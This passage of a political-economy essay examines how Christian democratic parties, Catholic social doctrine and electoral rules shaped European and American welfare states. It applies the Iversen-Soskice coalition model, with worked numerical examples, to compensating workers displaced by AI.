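Van Kersbergen (1995) called the type of welfare state that Christian democrats later built "social capitalism". In his account, the parties survived by mediating between the interest groups inside them, mainly through social policy. Each settlement gave these groups a reason to stay, which kept the party in power to make the next one. Social policy differed between countries because the parties contained different mixes of workers, farmers, employers and church bodies.

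Insurance suited religious parties, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of a party's voters are labourers, who earn 20, and half are clerks, who earn 40. All are equally likely to lose their jobs, and all pay a tenth of their wages into a fund. If the fund pays everyone the same benefit, a labourer can expect to get back 3 for the 2 he pays in, and a clerk 3 for his 4, which gives the clerks a reason to leave for another party. If benefits are proportional to past wages, each gets back on average what he paid, and neither group has a reason to leave. Manow and van Kersbergen (2006) write in *The impact of class coalitions, cleavage structures and church–state conflicts* that contributions "naturally" seemed to limit redistribution, and so eased the conflict between Catholic workers and the Catholic middle class.

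West Germany's pension reform of 1957 followed this logic. Wilfrid Schreiber, who ran an association of Catholic employers, had proposed that current workers' contributions should pay for current pensions and that pensions should rise with wages. The finance and economics ministers objected, as did much of business. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, a Catholic whose Christian Democratic Union also had many Protestant members, overruled them. The Social Democrats had their own pension plan, and an election was due that September. The reform raised most existing pensions by more than half, and Adenauer's party won an outright majority. The size of a pension still depended on what the pensioner had earned at work.

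The parties also influenced family life. Pius XI had called it an "intolerable abuse" that fathers' low wages forced mothers to work outside the home, and wanted every adult working man to earn enough for a family. Christian democratic governments supported that arrangement with taxes and benefits that favoured one-earner couples, and built few nurseries. Until 1977, West Germany's civil code allowed a wife to take a job only if it was compatible with her duties in the home. She was insured mainly through her husband, so if he lost his job to a machine, the household's whole claim depended on his record.

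Church bodies also kept running hospitals, old people's homes and kindergartens, increasingly with public money. In 1961 German law gave such charities some priority over public agencies in providing social services. Caritas, the Catholic charity, employs around 700,000 people and is one of the country's largest employers. In the Nordic countries public authorities provide most of these services themselves.

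Huber and Stephens, in *Revisiting van Kersbergen's contrast of Christian democratic vs. social democratic social policy*, updated their count of the cabinet seats held by Christian democratic and left-wing parties in rich democracies and compared it with the generosity of sickness, unemployment and pension benefits. A country that neither party family has ever governed scores about 25 on their generosity index. In their simplest estimate, twenty years of purely Christian democratic government is associated with about 3.4 extra points, and twenty years of left-wing government with about 4.8. When they allow for other influences, such as voting systems and trade, the Christian democratic effect falls to a little over half the left's but remains clear.

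Christian democratic government had little or no effect on parental leave and daycare, or on total spending on education, daycare and help for job seekers, though Huber and Stephens had expected it to reduce that total. The parties seem to have given such spending a low priority rather than opposed it. The programs they expanded would support displaced workers while they were out of work, but the ones they neglected might have helped those workers find new jobs.

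The difference became obvious when continental Europe lost much of its heavy industry after 1973. Governments of several parties, Christian democrats among them, paid older men to leave work. Dutch employers, with the unions' agreement, moved people they no longer needed onto disability benefit. By around 1990, close to a million people were drawing it in a country of 15 million. These older men were better compensated than almost any displaced Americans. The next generation left school to find high payroll charges and few openings, and had no earnings record that would entitle them to benefits.

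### Lutheran and Reformed countries

Manow and van Kersbergen, in *Religion and the Western Welfare State*, criticise earlier welfare-state research, including van Kersbergen's own, for treating Protestantism as irrelevant or uniform. The Lutheran churches of Scandinavia and much of Germany had been part of the state since the Reformation. They had little to lose when the state took charge of schools and poor relief, and they often welcomed the change. The Nordic countries had no religious conflict on the continental scale and developed no strong Catholic-style party.

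Reformed Protestants, such as Calvinists, Baptists and the British Dissenters, mostly distrusted the state, which had at times persecuted them. They preferred self-help and voluntary charity. Manow and van Kersbergen conclude that Reformed Protestant influence delayed and limited social insurance. Consistent with this, Germany and Sweden passed their first insurance laws sooner after industrialising than Britain and the United States. But Britain and the United States industrialised earlier, when there was no foreign scheme to copy, so this comparison can't separate the effect of religion from that of timing.

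The Netherlands is a better test, because it industrialised late and had strong Calvinist and Catholic parties. It did not legislate for compulsory unemployment insurance until 1949, fifteen years after Sweden began subsidising its union funds. Dutch workers also waited until 1930 for sickness insurance that parliament had passed into law in 1913, largely because the parties could not agree on whether public bodies or associations of employers and workers should run it. Calvinists and Catholics both had a principled reason to care who ran it.

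Such a delay need not be permanent. Switzerland, the home of Calvinism, had almost no unemployment and almost no unemployment insurance before the mid-1970s. When unemployment rose slightly, Huber and Stephens report, the government replaced the old system with one whose benefits were around the 90th percentile of their international measure. A rich country with few unemployed people could afford such benefits.

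Religion may also have had an effect through much older institutions. Sigrun Kahl (2005) compares how Catholic, Lutheran and Reformed societies treated the poor in *The Religious Roots of Modern Poverty Policy*, and argues that the patterns survive in today's social assistance, the last-resort help for people with no insurance claim. Catholics saw almsgiving as good for the giver's soul and left relief largely to church institutions. Lutheran towns pooled relief in a publicly controlled common chest and expected people who could work to do so. Reformed Protestants tended to treat idleness as a sign of moral failure and relied more on the workhouse.

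Her account fits some recent facts. Italy had no national minimum income scheme until 2018, and Spain had none until 2020. The young people who seem to be losing most from AI so far would depend on this kind of help. A country with generous Christian democratic insurance can still offer them very little.

### Doctrine or votes?

Pius XI was sure that the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* had brought about the new labour laws. He acknowledged that some rulers had acted earlier, but he gave the encyclical great credit for whatever improvement workers had seen since. He was not a neutral judge, and there are several reasons to give it less credit than he did.

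In France, anticlerical politicians built up public assistance partly to take it away from the church, and a large Christian democratic party existed only briefly, after 1944. Yet France ended up with social insurance much like Germany's. Italian liberals had also begun social legislation against the church's wishes. Manow and van Kersbergen quote the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who noticed that Catholic militants in Austria and enemies of the church in France had enacted almost identical laws. So countries did not need Catholic doctrine to have social insurance, even of the continental kind.

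Italy also shows that the doctrine was not enough. The Christian Democrats led or dominated every Italian government from 1945 until 1981 and remained in office until their party collapsed in the early 1990s. According to Manow and van Kersbergen, the party used the welfare state mainly for patronage, to attract voters and reduce its dependence on the bishops. Disability pensions were especially useful because officials had discretion over who counted as disabled. By the 1970s, these pensions outnumbered old-age pensions in parts of the poor South.

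Italian governments froze the ordinary unemployment benefit at 800 lire a day from 1974 until 1988, by which time it was worth about 60 American cents. Meanwhile, workers temporarily laid off by large industrial firms could draw around 80% of their lost pay from a separate fund, often for years. These workers had strong unions, and their employers were glad to have the fund pay their surplus staff. Papal teaching would not have put the poorest of the unemployed last, so it did not decide who was compensated.

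Competition for workers' votes explains more than doctrine does. Pius XI admitted that socialist and communist unions had more members than Catholic ones, and presented Catholic associations as a defence against them. As late as 1954, the Dutch bishops threatened to refuse the sacraments to Catholics who joined the socialist trade union federation. A party that expected to lose its workers to the socialists had a strong reason to offer them something, whatever it believed about the just wage. Adenauer's pension reform looks like an example.

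Yet rivalry with socialists doesn't fully explain what the parties did. It gave them a reason to spend money, but nurseries and public clinics would have served that purpose as well as family benefits and church hospitals. Their choice probably owed something to belief, although the church also had an interest in keeping its hospitals. The pope's 1891 letter also mattered inside the parties. Before it, a Catholic mill owner could dismiss a minimum wage or a union as socialism. Afterwards, doing so meant disagreeing with the pope, and the workers' wing could quote the letter at party meetings. It seems most plausible that the socialists made compensation politically necessary, while the doctrine made it easier for richer Catholics to accept and influenced what form it took.

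The American record supports the same conclusion, since the United States had Catholic social doctrine but never had a religious party based on it. Father John Ryan based *A Living Wage* (1906) on *Rerum Novarum*. He also drafted a programme that a committee of American bishops issued in 1919, calling for a legal minimum wage and insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age. Congress enacted parts of it in the 1930s, and Ryan became a prominent supporter of Franklin Roosevelt. Priests ran labour schools for union members, and Philip Murray, who led the Congress of Industrial Organizations in the 1940s, drew his ideas about industry councils from the encyclicals.

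Opponents of these causes found support in the same texts. Leo had written that the state must not intrude on a father's authority over his children. In 1924 Cardinal William O'Connell of Boston campaigned on similar grounds against a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress regulate child labour, and Massachusetts voters rejected it by nearly three to one. Catholic activists used Leo's condemnation of socialism against the left wing of the unions. In the 1950s Edward Keller, a priest and economist at the University of Notre Dame, defended "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that make workers pay a union, while most Catholic labour experts argued that the encyclicals supported the opposite position. American Catholics could go on disagreeing because no party depended on settling the matter, whereas a Catholic party in Belgium or Germany eventually had to choose one reading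 and put it into law.

### Leo XIV on artificial intelligence

After the American cardinal Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen the name Leo mainly because of Leo XIII, and that AI was part of another industrial revolution. A year later he signed an encyclical "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican's bulletin *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates the signature to 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released the text ten days later.

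In paragraphs 148 to 164, on employment, Leo XIV treats work as more than a way to earn an income. He therefore holds that financial aid to people who lose their jobs may be needed but cannot be the "sole response". He also calls for redistribution and admits that the instruments that served earlier generations are no longer enough.

This gives supporters of a universal cash payment only partial encouragement. A cheque would replace the wage but not the other things Leo XIV thinks people get from working. His position is closer to that of Gene Sperling, who would use the gains from AI to create jobs in care and education, and it would also suit a union that wanted employers to keep taking trainees. If the faster AI forecasts prove right, governments might have to choose between paying for work that machines could do more cheaply and accepting that many people will live without a job. Pius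 XI's remark that labour is not the only title to an income would lend some support to the second choice, but under a doctrine that values work so highly, that choice will always look like a defeat.

The call for redistribution is a change of emphasis from 1891, when Leo XIII was more worried about excessive taxes and left most giving to charity. But his reasoning on wages still applies. He argued that a bargain is not free if one side must accept it to live. This is also true of a programmer who takes half her old salary because software does the rest of her job. If she has a claim in justice while she is badly paid, it would be odd for her to lose it once nobody will hire her at all.

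### What would have to take the place of the old movement

Catholic teaching led to compensation where the church had a mass membership that obeyed it or at least listened to it, unions tied to the Catholic movement, and a party that would lose office if workers stopped supporting it. All three are weaker now than they were then.

In 1950 about half of West Germany's Catholics attended Mass on a typical Sunday. By 2024 fewer than 7% of German Catholics did. Catholics and mainline Protestants together now make up less than half of Germany's population. Religious parties' share of cabinet seats in the countries Huber and Stephens studied fell from 13% in the 1990s to 9% between 2013 and 2017, with a brief rise during the financial crisis. Huber and Stephens do not expect a change of that size to affect existing benefits much, since benefits are hard to cut once people rely on them. But they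 think ambitious new programmes are unlikely, because shrinking parties have to govern in coalitions that agree on less. Compensating workers displaced by AI would probably require such a programme.

The unions have lasted better in some places. Belgium's Christian union confederation still has about one and a half million members in a country of under 12 million, many more than attend church regularly. One reason is that Belgian unions pay out unemployment benefits on the state's behalf, which gives people who lose their jobs a reason to stay in the union or join it. The unemployed American miners who lost their union health cards had no such tie to their union. If other governments let unions or professional associations deliver benefits to people displaced by AI, those bodies would have a lasting interest in defending the benefits and recruiting people without work. This would apply the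 principle of subsidiarity without requiring religious belief.

Congregations can also win gains for workers without a political party. In Baltimore in the early 1990s, clergy noticed that people with full-time jobs were coming to church food pantries. Their organisation, BUILD, joined with a public employees' union, and in 1994 the city passed a law requiring its contractors to pay a living wage. Campaigners in many other cities copied it. The churches provided members and moral standing, and the union provided staff and a direct interest in the result. But the city could change the contractors' terms because it was their customer, and no city has similar leverage over a company that replaces its junior analysts with software.

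So far, religious groups have acted mostly as moral advisers on AI policy. In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles such as transparency and inclusion. Pope Francis addressed the leaders of the G7 in 2024 and asked them to ban autonomous weapons. In 2025 American Catholic bishops sent Congress principles that included protection for workers, and two evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about the dangers of machines that nobody could control. Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, said in May 2025 that the church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. None of these efforts has secured money for displaced workers, and few asked for any. Adenauer's ministers had to listen to Catholic workers because the workers could vote for someone else, but a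 politician who welcomes the pope's guidance on AI can ignore it without that risk.

The party is the hardest part to replace. A successor, religious or not, would need supporters who gain from AI, supporters who lose from it, and a loyalty strong enough to keep both groups together while they argued about money. Class-based parties struggle with this, as do parties whose voters mostly have degrees and good jobs. National identity could provide that loyalty. Huber and Stephens observe that most of the newer parties of the right have adopted a "welfare state for citizens" and have not pressed for major cuts. Such parties attract both business owners and workers, much as the Catholic parties did. They might well compensate displaced citizens, but they would probably leave out immigrants, and most have no unions of their own to hold them to a promise.

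Young graduates would be a poor fit for most of these substitutes. In most rich countries they are less religious than their parents, they rarely belong to unions, and many of them dislike the nationalist right. But a party of older homeowners might take an interest in compensation once enough of its voters have an unemployed son or daughter at home. The Catholic parties also began to care about workers' insurance only after they realised how many of their own voters needed it.

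## Electoral rules and the coalitions that built welfare states

A party for Catholic workers or small farmers can do little for them unless it wins seats. Under proportional rules, a party with 15% of the vote can expect about 15% of the seats and perhaps a place in government. Majoritarian systems give each seat to the leading candidate in a district, so a party whose 15% is spread evenly across the country may win nothing. Most of continental Europe and Scandinavia uses proportional rules, while Britain, Canada and the United States use majoritarian ones.

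Majoritarian countries also tend to do less for people on low incomes. Iversen and Soskice (2006) report in *Electoral Institutions and the Politics of Coalitions* that taxes and benefits reduced the poverty rate by 13% in the United States in 1994, compared with 82% in Sweden. They think that neither inequality nor union strength explains such gaps well, and that voting rules largely determine which classes find it worthwhile to govern together.

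### Three classes and two voting systems

Their model divides voters into three classes of equal size, with low, middle and high incomes. Each class has a taxable capacity, which is the most a government can take from it before higher taxes stop being worth collecting. This capacity is zero for the low-income class and largest for the high-income class (0 = T(L) < T(M) < T(H)). If T(M) is 20 and T(H) is 80, the government can raise at most 100, and it pays out whatever it raises.

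The model also rules out regressive transfers, so no class can gain more from the state than a poorer class. Iversen and Soskice defend this assumption by pointing out that rich democracies almost always redistribute downwards, at least mildly. They think a free press, unions and the right to demonstrate help poorer people resist regressive transfers.

Under proportional rules each class has its own party, and two of the three must form a coalition. If the left and centre parties govern together, they tax both richer classes fully and split the 100 evenly. The middle class pays 20 and receives 50, so it gains 30. If the centre governs with the right, it must let the poor gain as much as the middle class does, and the most it can get is 20. The centre party therefore prefers the left. It can't get better terms by threatening to join the right, because the left knows this would leave the middle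 class worse off.

Majoritarian rules leave two main parties, one centre-left and one centre-right. Both need middle-class votes to win, so both promise the middle class's favourite policy, taxing only the rich and sharing the 80 with the poor. But voters can't enforce the promise. If the centre-left party wins, its poorer supporters may take control, tax the middle class as well and keep everything. If the centre-right party wins, its richer supporters may take control and abolish the taxes.

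| Government | Low-income class | Middle class | High-income class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and centre parties (proportional) | +50 | +30 | −80 |
| Right and centre parties (proportional) | +20 | +20 | −40 |
| Either main party, promise kept (majoritarian) | +40 | +40 | −80 |
| Centre-left party, promise broken (majoritarian) | +100 | −20 | −80 |
| Centre-right party, promise broken (majoritarian) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

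Suppose each party keeps its promise with probability 0.7. The middle class can expect 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 22 from the centre-left and 0.7 × 40 = 28 from the centre-right. The difference of 6 is (1 − 0.7) × T(M), the chance of a broken promise multiplied by the extra tax the middle class could have to pay. The middle class votes for the right, even though it would like to tax the rich, because it would lose less if a right-wing government broke its promise.

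The left can still win if voters trust its leader more. In this example, a centre-left leader with an 80% chance of keeping the promise would do as well as a rival with a 70% chance. Over many elections, with leaders of varying reliability on both sides, the right wins with probability ½ × (1 + 1/(1 + τ)), where τ is what the middle class gains if the left keeps its promise divided by what it loses if the left breaks it. Here τ is 40/20 = 2, so the right wins two elections out of three.

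A left-wing party can try to earn middle-class voters' trust by ruling out some tax rises in advance. Before the 2024 British election, Labour promised not to raise the main rates of income tax, national insurance or value added tax. A pledge like that reassures these voters but leaves less money for compensation.

### Who governed, and how much they redistributed

The postwar record broadly fits the model. Between 1945 and 1998, left and centre-left governments held office for 342 years in nine proportional countries, and right and centre-right governments for 120. In eight majoritarian countries, the left governed for 86 years and the right for 256. Germany was the only exception, with 34 years of the right and 16 of the left. Its small liberal party usually preferred the Christian Democrats, who already had to satisfy workers within their own ranks.

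Because these totals might simply mean that Swedes are more left-wing than Americans, Iversen and Soskice also compared each government with the middle of its own parliament. By that measure, the right governed for 37% of years under proportional rules and 66% under majoritarian ones, a smaller but still large gap. In the countries with good income data, governments further to the right reduced inequality less. Proportional countries also redistributed more than majoritarian ones with similar governments.

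Iversen and Soskice qualify this pattern in their later work on the nineteenth-century origins of these differences. Relative to their own parliaments, 71% of governments were centre-left in proportional countries without a strong Christian democratic party, compared with 57% in those with one. A centre party has less reason to ally with the left when it can govern with Christian democrats who are already close to the centre.

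### Farmers in the north, Catholics on the continent

Manow accepts the model for majoritarian countries but thinks it explains too little about what kind of welfare state other countries built. That depended on which party the social democrats had to bargain with. The Nordic countries became mass democracies while much of the population still farmed, and farmers formed their own parties. On the continent, the conflict between church and state had already produced Catholic parties, which attracted many rural voters. Social democrats therefore formed red-green coalitions with farmers in the north and red-black coalitions with Christian democrats in much of the rest of western Europe.

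Manow's averages for 1945 to 1999 show how sharply the two regions differed. His northern group is Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland.

| Party family | Vote share, Nordic countries | Years in office, Nordic countries | Vote share, continent | Years in office, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' parties | 15.5% | 18.2 | 1.7% | 2.1 |
| Religious parties | 3.0% | 6.4 | 30.1% | 43.5 |
| Social democrats | 36.7% | 44.7 | 28.8% | 34.3 |

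Years in office understate the farmers' influence, because Nordic social democrats often governed without a majority and relied on a farmers' party to pass their laws. Farmers could therefore insist on benefits that suited them. Social democrats favoured benefits that rose with past earnings, but small farmers wanted the same flat payment for everyone, because their incomes changed with every harvest and, like graduates looking for a first job today, they had no long record of wages.

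Farmers also wanted universal benefits to be funded by taxes, preferably on consumer goods. They already paid for poor relief through direct taxes on land, and a tax on goods would shift some of the burden to people in towns. So the universal benefits that the Nordic countries later became famous for began partly as a way for landowners to pay less. Christian democrats did not share the farmers' objection to earnings-related insurance.

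### The Kanslergade agreement

The best-known red-green bargain came in Denmark in January 1933. Thorvald Stauning's Social Democrats governed with the Radical Liberals, who represented many smallholders. The two parties had a majority in the lower house but not the upper, so to pass a law they needed help from the Conservatives or Venstre, the party of the larger farmers, which believed in free markets and had long fought the unions.

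The Depression had hurt both parties' supporters badly. *The Kanslergade settlement* (Christiansen, 2013) puts average unemployment among insured workers at about 32% in 1932. The value of farm production had halved in three years, and creditors were forcing the sale of nearly five times as many farms as in 1929. Employers demanded a 20% pay cut and threatened to lock out their workers from 1 February. On 28 January the government introduced a bill to ban the lockout and extend existing wage agreements for a year. Venstre signalled that it could help if the farmers got what they wanted.

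The negotiators met for 18 hours in Stauning's flat on Kanslergade, a street in Copenhagen. When the talks broke down late at night, Stauning sent his partner to the cellar for the last bottle of whisky, and the negotiators reached an agreement before morning. The farmers got relief on their debts and property taxes, and a devaluation of the krone, which made Danish exports cheaper abroad. The workers kept their wages, although the devaluation raised prices.

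Venstre also agreed to abstain in the upper house on a social reform it disliked, so the governing parties could pass it. The social minister, K. K. Steincke, had published a detailed draft in 1920 and spent four years looking for a majority. His reform replaced the discretion of local officials with fixed rates of support. It also let most people on public assistance keep the right to vote.

Danes have often celebrated the agreement for saving their democracy from the fate of Germany's, where Hitler became chancellor the same day. The article *Kanslergadeforliget, Socialreformen 1933 og de parlamentariske mellemregninger* doubts that Danish democracy was in serious danger. It argues that the Social Democrats probably feared losing the votes of unemployed supporters who claimed relief, while Venstre wanted to rescue its farmers. If that is right, the agreement is a more useful precedent for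 displaced workers, because neither side had to sympathize with the other.

The case only partly fits the model. The coalition that Iversen and Soskice would predict was already in government, and it needed Venstre only to get the bargain through the upper house. The government could secure a majority in three days of crisis because Steincke had already spent years preparing the reform. Sweden's Social Democrats made a similar bargain with farmers later in 1933, and Norway's Labour Party followed in 1935.

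### France and Italy

France has a large welfare state and majoritarian elections, and the right has governed for most of the time since 1958. Manow explains this by timing. France built much of its postwar system under the Fourth Republic, which had proportional elections and, for a while, a strong Christian democratic party. The benefits remained after the electoral rules changed in 1958.

Italy is harder to explain. It had proportional elections, but its left was split, and the other parties kept the large Communist Party out of national government after 1947. The Christian Democrats could therefore shape the welfare state without a deal with a united left. Iversen and Soskice still count Italy among the countries with mostly centre-left governments. But in their data, Italian taxes and benefits reduced inequality among working-age families by only 12%, compared with 18% in the United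 States. The Italian figure understates the reduction because it starts from incomes after tax, so the true difference may be small or go the other way.

Germany's figure of 19% does not have that problem, and it is below Britain's 23%. Leaving out pensioners makes the German welfare state look less generous than it was, since pensions were its largest programme. But most displaced workers are of working age. For them, Germany's proportional elections and strong Christian democratic party did not guarantee more redistribution than in Britain, which had neither.

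### The New Deal

The United States passed the Social Security Act under majoritarian rules. This is consistent with the model, in which the left can win under such rules if voters trust it enough. By 1932 the Depression had discredited the Republicans, and after the 1934 elections Democrats held 322 of 435 House seats and 69 of 96 Senate seats.

In the United States, the interests that formed separate parties in Denmark had to reach agreement within the Democratic Party. Franklin Roosevelt's supporters included northern factory workers, many farmers, and white southerners, whose states had almost no Republican opposition. Southern members of Congress kept their seats for decades and rose to lead the important committees. Robert Doughton of North Carolina chaired the House committee that handled the Social Security bill, and Pat Harrison of Mississippi chaired the Senate one.

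Farmers received their share first. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 compensated them for the Depression by paying them to grow less so that prices would rise. Much of the money went to landowners, some of whom then evicted the tenants and sharecroppers who had worked the land now left unplanted.

The 1935 Act created state-run unemployment insurance and pensions for industrial and commercial workers. Workers and employers funded the pensions through contributions, and middle-income voters had less to fear because their contributions earned them pensions of their own. The Act excluded farm labourers and domestic servants from both schemes. This left out roughly two-thirds of black workers, although most of those excluded were white.

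Many historians attribute the exclusion to southern Democrats, who wanted to keep farm labour cheap and dependent. Others, including Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, point out that the Treasury asked for it because it expected trouble collecting contributions from small employers. The evidence of southern influence is clearer elsewhere in the Act, where southern members of Congress helped remove a requirement that state aid for the elderly poor be enough for "decency and health". That requirement might have let Washington decide how much southern states paid black people.

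Congress brought most regular farm and domestic workers into the pension scheme in the 1950s. Until then, few members had much to lose by leaving them out, because Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most black citizens from voting. The poll tax also kept many poor white people from voting. Mississippi sharecroppers had no equivalent of the Danish smallholders' party, which could refuse to support a law.

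### How much do electoral rules explain?

The figures for years in office are weaker evidence than they appear. Iversen and Soskice left out governments that an expert survey rated as centrist, arguing that these neither confirm nor contradict the model. This removed every year of Democratic government in the United States and of Liberal government in Canada. Höhmann and Tober's *Electoral Rules and Partisan Control of Government* restored those years and judged parties by their manifestos instead of by expert ratings. Only 49.5% of governments in majoritarian countries were then on the right compared with their own parliaments. Under proportional rules, 61.6% were still on the left, but the gap between the two systems in the left's share of governments shrank from 29 percentage points to 11.

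Höhmann and Tober seem right about the exclusion, because a model of two-party competition is hard to test in the United States after removing one of the two parties. They also found no effect when they compared each country only with itself over time, but this is less damaging, because few countries changed their electoral rules enough for the comparison to be informative.

Majoritarian elections may also favour the right because of where left-wing voters live, apart from any middle-class fear of taxes. These voters are concentrated in cities, so their parties win some districts by huge margins and narrowly lose many others. Döring and Manow (2015), in *Is Proportional Representation More Favourable to the Left?*, examined 675 cabinets in parliamentary democracies and found signs of both causes. People in majoritarian countries voted further to the right, and the conversion of votes into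 seats moved parliaments further right still.

Generous countries may have chosen proportional rules, rather than becoming generous because of them. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007), in *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*, reject the older view that a divided right adopted proportional rules to protect itself against the rising left. Iversen and Soskice argue that employers who already cooperated closely with skilled workers accepted these rules because they made cooperation easier. Those employers also had their own reasons to accept generous benefits. On this account, a country that copied the voting system without the economy behind it might see little change in its welfare state.

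New Zealand offers the best test of cause and effect, because it replaced majoritarian elections with proportional ones in the 1990s. Górecki and Pierzgalski (2023), in *Electoral Systems, Partisan Politics, and Income Redistribution*, compared it with six majoritarian democracies. After the reform, the right governed less and the state redistributed more than the comparison suggested they would have without it. But New Zealanders voted for the reform after a decade of unpopular free-market policies, so they might have turned towards redistribution anyway.

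My main doubt is about the assumption that no government can leave out the poor. In the example above, suppose the centre and right parties could share the 100. The middle class would then gain 30, the rich would lose only 30 and the poor would get nothing. Since the middle class would also gain 30 from a coalition with the left, it would no longer have a reason to prefer the left. Proportional rules therefore give the poor an advantage only if something else protects them from exclusion, and American farm workers in 1935 had no such protection.

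*Democratic Limits to Redistribution* (Iversen and Soskice, 2015) argues that low-skilled workers have lost much of their political influence. In mass-production factories, skilled workers depended on semi-skilled ones, so unions had to look after both. Low-skilled people now work mostly in separate service jobs, and centre parties have less reason to care about them. When labour markets worsened, many continental governments did much less for those affected than Nordic governments did, and by some measures less than majoritarian ones. They mostly protected skilled workers who still had secure jobs.

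The same article finds that centre-left coalitions were more common where the right was strong and independent than where the left was strong. A centre party allies with the left when the alternative is a right-wing party too extreme to work with. The Nordic social democrats' success therefore depended partly on how unattractive their opponents were, and Iversen and Soskice warned that this success could end if the Nordic right became more moderate.

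### What the model implies for AI

None of this evidence concerns AI, and applying the model to it is my extrapolation. AI could change both taxable capacities. If it lowered middle-class salaries enough to cut T(M) from 20 to 10, the middle class would have less to lose from a left-wing government that broke its promise. Its incentive to prefer the right under majoritarian rules, (1 − 0.7) × T(M), would fall from 6 to 3, and the right's chance of winning an average election from 67% to 60%.

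But if the owners of AI companies could move their profits abroad, T(H) might fall too. Halving it to 40 would bring the right's chances back to 67%, because those chances depend on the ratio of the two capacities. The promised payment to the middle class would also fall from 40 to 20. If governments could instead tax AI profits and raise T(H) to 120, the right's chances would fall to 57%.

Under proportional rules, the centre's gain from governing with the left is half the difference between T(H) and T(M). This gain would rise from 30 to 35 if only middle-class salaries fell, but drop to 15 if T(H) also halved. The left would remain the better partner in both cases.

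Theorists disagree about how inequality affects majoritarian elections. Iversen and Soskice suggested that rising inequality would make the middle class more afraid of the poor and so help the right. According to Höhmann and Tober, the political scientist Michael Becher expects a wider gap between the middle class and the rich to help the left. The formula supports Becher if AI lowers most salaries while profits rise. Iversen and Soskice's suggestion is more plausible if AI mainly displaces junior staff, because that would widen the gap between the middle class and those below it.

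Trust could matter more than either tax capacity. If many displaced people joined the centre-left party, other voters might expect it to favour the displaced. Suppose T(M) has fallen to 10, T(H) is still 80, and the chance that the left keeps its promise drops from 0.7 to 0.6. The middle class then expects 20 from the left and 28 from the right. The gap has grown from the original 6 to 8, so a modest loss of trust would more than cancel the effect of lower salaries. The party might limit the damage by paying compensation from a separate fund with its own tax, much as contributions made the American pension scheme look safer in 1935.

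Where displaced workers live would matter too. Many of the young graduates in exposed occupations live in large cities. In majoritarian countries, the left already wins most seats in those cities, so a hundred thousand angry graduates in London or New York might change fewer results than ten thousand in marginal districts.

### Who could take the farmers' place?

Venstre had votes that the Danish government lacked, and it wanted something the government could give. A coalition to compensate displaced office workers today also needs to bring in people who would not otherwise vote for compensation. Green parties are the most obvious partners because many of their voters are young, educated and in jobs exposed to AI, and Finland's Greens have long supported a basic income. But Green voters mostly overlap with the people who would receive compensation.

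Rural voters would strengthen such a coalition because they live near much of the land, water and electricity that data centers need, and American towns have shown they are willing to refuse it. The US Senate gives thinly populated states the same number of seats as California, so senators from rural states have the kind of power that Venstre had in the Danish upper house. A modern Kanslergade agreement might offer rural areas cheaper electricity and money for schools in return for votes for income support. The alliance would be hard to build, though, because rural Americans mostly vote Republican, young urban graduates mostly vote Democratic, and the two groups disagree about immigration, guns and abortion.

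Sweden's Centre Party shows how far such divisions can change a coalition. As a farmers' party, it built much of the Swedish welfare state with the Social Democrats. It now has many urban voters and favours free markets. In 2019 it let the Social Democrats stay in office, largely to keep the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats away from power. In return, the Social Democrats agreed to abolish an extra tax on high incomes.

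Christian democrats are also less able to play the role they once did. Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed another coalition government in May 2025, after winning about 45% of the vote between them, down from 91% in 1976. Such a government has a strong interest in protecting the older voters who still support the two parties, most of whom are retired or have long earnings records.

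Anti-immigration parties have won over many of the low-skilled workers who used to vote for the left, but these parties can sometimes be persuaded to vote for compensation. In 2020 Denmark's Social Democrats, who had adopted a strict immigration policy, agreed with the Danish People's Party and two left-wing parties to let people with long careers retire early. Someone who had worked for at least 42 years by the age of 61 could retire up to three years before the normal pension age. The deal shows that parties that are otherwise far apart can agree on economic policy, but it offers almost nothing to a graduate looking for a first job.

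A coalition of this kind would also be tempted to save money by leaving out immigrants, much as the American coalition left out farm workers. Many immigrants work in jobs that AI can already do in part. A programmer in the United States on an H-1B visa, for example, generally has 60 days after a layoff to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave. She pays American taxes but cannot vote, so a party could exclude her from compensation without losing her vote.

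## When the middle class shares the risk

In Iversen and Soskice's model, the middle class votes for benefits only when it expects to receive more than it pays. But people also pay for protection against losses they may never suffer. Most homeowners spend more on fire insurance than they ever claim, and few regret it. If middle-income voters think they could lose their jobs to AI, they may want compensation for displaced workers because they might need it themselves.

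### A vote on insurance

Suppose one worker in ten loses a job each year. Every worker pays 2 into a fund, and the fund pays 20 to each person who loses a job, so it breaks even. If only the poorest third of workers is at risk, three in ten of them lose their jobs. A worker in that third pays 2 and gets back 6 on average. The other two-thirds pay 2 and get nothing back, so they outvote the poorest third by two to one unless some of them are generous enough to support the fund anyway.

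If instead one in ten workers in each third loses a job, each worker pays 2 and gets 2 back on average. Receiving 20 matters much more to someone without a wage than paying 2 does to someone with one, so all three groups have a reason to vote for the fund, even though it costs the same and helps as many people as before.

The fund can win a majority even when workers face unequal risks. Suppose money is worth 1.5 times as much to people when they are out of work. A worker then supports the fund if her chance of losing her job is above about 6.7%, because 0.067 × 20 × 1.5 is about 2. With risks of 20% for the poorest third, 7% for the middle third and 3% for the richest third, the fund wins by two to one. If the middle third's risk fell to 6%, the fund would lose by the same margin. Most real schemes charge higher earners more, so those earners would have to feel more at risk than this to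 support one.

### How the middle classes came to want insurance

The historian Peter Baldwin found self-interest of this kind behind much of Europe's social legislation. In *Class, Interest and the Welfare State* (1989), a reply to a critic of his research on five countries, he divided people into "risk categories" according to whether they would gain or lose from pooling their risks with others. Workers often, but not always, had the most to gain. He objected to the assumption in power resources theory that workers want to share risks and the middle classes want to prevent it.

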